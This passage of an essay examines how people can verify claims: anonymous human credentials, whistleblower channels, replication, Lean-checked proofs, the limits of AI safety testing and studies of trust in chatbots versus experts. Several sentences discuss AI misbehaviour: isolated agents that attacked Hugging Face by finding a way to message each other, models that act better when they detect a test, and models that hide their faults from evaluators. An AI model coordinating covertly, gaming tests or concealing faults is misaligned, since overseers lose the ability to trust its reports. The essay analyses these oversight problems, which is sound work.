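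Identity checks would not have helped in the cases of Hancock or 3M's expert, because nobody doubted who they were. A check shows who vouches for a text, but not who wrote it or whether it is true. It does make errors easier to punish, as when the judge refused Hancock's declaration.

Some proposals would let people prove they are human without giving their name. A government office or another issuer would check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and then put one on the applicant's phone. When a website asks, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website receives a code that stays the same each time the person visits but differs from the codes other sites receive. The site can therefore limit each person to one account or one comment, and websites can't compare codes to track people.

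An agency that required such credentials would be much harder to flood with comments from people who don't exist or never agreed to send them. But a campaign could pay real people to lend their credentials, and a credential holder can still paste in AI text. The credential also doesn't show expertise, so an official reading a warning about an AI system would know that a person sent it, but not whether that person understands the system.

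Identity checks would do the most harm to witnesses who can't safely give their names. If officials and editors stop reading unverified messages, an employee who has found a dangerous fault must either risk their job or stay silent. A credential could in theory prove that the sender works for a particular company without revealing who they are. But the company would probably have to issue the credential, and it has little reason to help its critics. The contents of the warning can also identify its author. If only eight of the company's 2,000 staff ran the test it describes, the company can narrow the search to those eight, however well the credential works.

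A trusted intermediary can help, as when a journalist verifies a source's identity and then publishes the claim without the name. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an official channel of this kind. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces some of the AI Act's rules, promises confidentiality to people who work with AI providers and report possible violations to it. Officials can then investigate without relying only on those people's word. The public still has to trust the journalist or the officials to have checked properly.

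### Open data and machine-checked proofs

Researchers can reduce the need for trust by publishing their data and code so that others can repeat the analysis. Repeating it can expose mistakes in the calculation, but the data could still be invented or badly collected. A replication, in which another team runs the study again and collects new data, is a stronger test.

Many findings fail when other researchers try to replicate them. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, cites a large psychology project that reproduced only 36 of 97 published results, judging by statistical significance. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second team may have been unlucky or worked under different conditions. Funding agencies prefer new work, so replications are rare, particularly in the social sciences. Laypeople can't run replications themselves, so they must trust the second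 team instead of the first.

In mathematics, readers can check a claim without trusting its author. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which n true-or-false switches must be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Roughly, the hypothesis was that every method for solving such puzzles needs a number of steps that grows like 2^(cn) in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The refutation gives a method whose worst-case number of steps grows more slowly than this.

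OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from steps it has already accepted. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models can do important mathematics, which Goldman would normally tell readers to allow for. Here they don't need to, because the program would reject a faulty step whoever wrote it.

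Some trust is still necessary, because someone has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the hypothesis in English. If the definition of a "step" were wrong, the computer could correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement is far shorter than the proof, and many specialists can inspect it. A verified proof also may not help anyone understand the result, a concern behind STOC's new rules. In this case, researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

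Most claims about the safety of an AI system can't be formally proved. Nobody has found a way to state "this model will not deceive the people overseeing it" precisely enough for Lean to check. Whether the model causes harm also depends on what people ask it to do and what other systems it can reach, which no proof about the model alone can cover. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that a particular program never passes messages between AI agents. But the agents might communicate by a route that the engineers left out of their description of the system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated but found a way to exchange messages.

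Evaluators therefore rely on tests, which cover only the cases they try. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is about

3/n.

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail up to 0.03% of the time. If people used it a million times a day, that would mean up to 300 failures daily. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, which they wouldn't if the model behaved better when it detected a test. Outsiders usually can't repeat the tests under the same conditions, because the company controls access to the model. Signed records could help a little by showing that the company released the same version the evaluators tested, but readers would still have to trust the evaluators' judgement about what to test.

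### Do people prefer AI advisers to experts?

Many people already check an expert's claims with a chatbot, but in direct comparisons they tend to rate human experts higher. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 1,059 German adults the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen in February 2024. Some read that it came from a chatbot, others that it came from a scientist called Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11, a gap of about half a standard deviation. They rated the information's credibility at 5.38 when it was attributed to the scientist and 4.96 when it was attributed to the chatbot.

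The researchers had predicted the opposite, because people often think of machines as free from personal bias. Participants saw the scientist as more objective, and this perception statistically accounted for most of the difference in trust. The chatbot still scored well above the midpoint. Participants only read a chat, and few thought the topic important, so the result may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot about their own illness.

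More recent research on financial advice had similar results. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures, including how easy it was to read. Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI* that, in a 2024 survey of 514 Danes, 18% agreed that they could trust generative AI and 36% disagreed.

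People may follow AI advice more readily than these ratings suggest. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) includes data from a 2022 experiment in which participants stated a belief, received advice labelled as human or AI, and then stated their belief again. Participants changed their beliefs in similar ways under both labels. So someone can say they trust a scientist more and still be just as willing to act on a chatbot's answer.

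No known study has shown that the people who understand AI least are also the most likely to follow it over an expert. The closest evidence is a survey of 900 Americans by Bingbing Zhang and Nihar Sreepada, part of a collection that *Exploring Engagement With Complex Information* (Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues, 2026) introduces. People who felt emotionally attached to generative AI also trusted it more, and this link was stronger among those who knew less about AI. But respondents weren't asked to choose between AI and experts.

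Knowledge of the subject may matter too. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment decisions, people with less investment expertise felt more influenced by the AI. They also moved further towards its advice, but that difference could be due to chance. Some evidence points in the other direction. Agergaard and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 people in seven countries in which those who used generative AI to look up science tended to know more about AI and its limits.

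### How AI advisers could help, and where they can't

Good AI advisers could make Goldman's novice much less helpless. A patient who can't follow a medical report can ask an AI adviser what each term means, what the strongest objection is and whether the cited studies support the conclusion. Few people could afford to ask a human specialist so many questions. An AI tool can also look up every reference, and that check might have caught the errors in the Deloitte report before the government received it.

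AI advisers can also have a track record, the kind of evidence Goldman valued most. Researchers can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers and publish its score, whereas few doctors ever take such a test. A reliable second opinion can greatly reduce the chance of error. If a doctor and an AI tool are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and the patient starts with no idea of the answer, then they are right about 99% of the time when they agree. If the doctor copied the answer from the same tool, the figure stays at 90%.

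The choice of tool also matters. Taddicken and colleagues summarise an audit of seven leading AI tools, which found that their safeguards against conspiracy theories varied widely between models and topics. A person who chooses a tool because it agrees with them is no better off than one who chooses an expert for the same reason.

Records, identity checks and AI tools all work least well when the question is about AI itself. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate is consulting OpenAI's own product. A rival company's model avoids that conflict of interest, but the rival may benefit if OpenAI's safeguards look inadequate. Track records are also harder to build, because nobody yet knows the answers to many questions about how advanced models will behave.

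The difficulty is greatest when the suspected fault is dishonesty. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a family of models hides its faults, and that an official asks one of these models to examine the others. An honest model that finds nothing wrong will say so, but a dishonest model will say the same. If both give a reassuring answer 95% of the time, then

P(hidden fault | reassurance) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 10%.

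The official has learned nothing, whereas in the earlier example a trusted evaluator's silence lowered the estimated chance of a hazard from 10% to 2.4%. A warning from the model could be more useful than its reassurance, particularly if the warning points to evidence people can check for themselves.

Evaluators still need AI tools when the records are too long for people to read, as they were for METR's investigators. As a precaution, they can use models from several developers, whose errors may be less alike. They can also plant known faults in the records and count how many the tools find. This gives the tools only a limited track record, because evaluators can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of.
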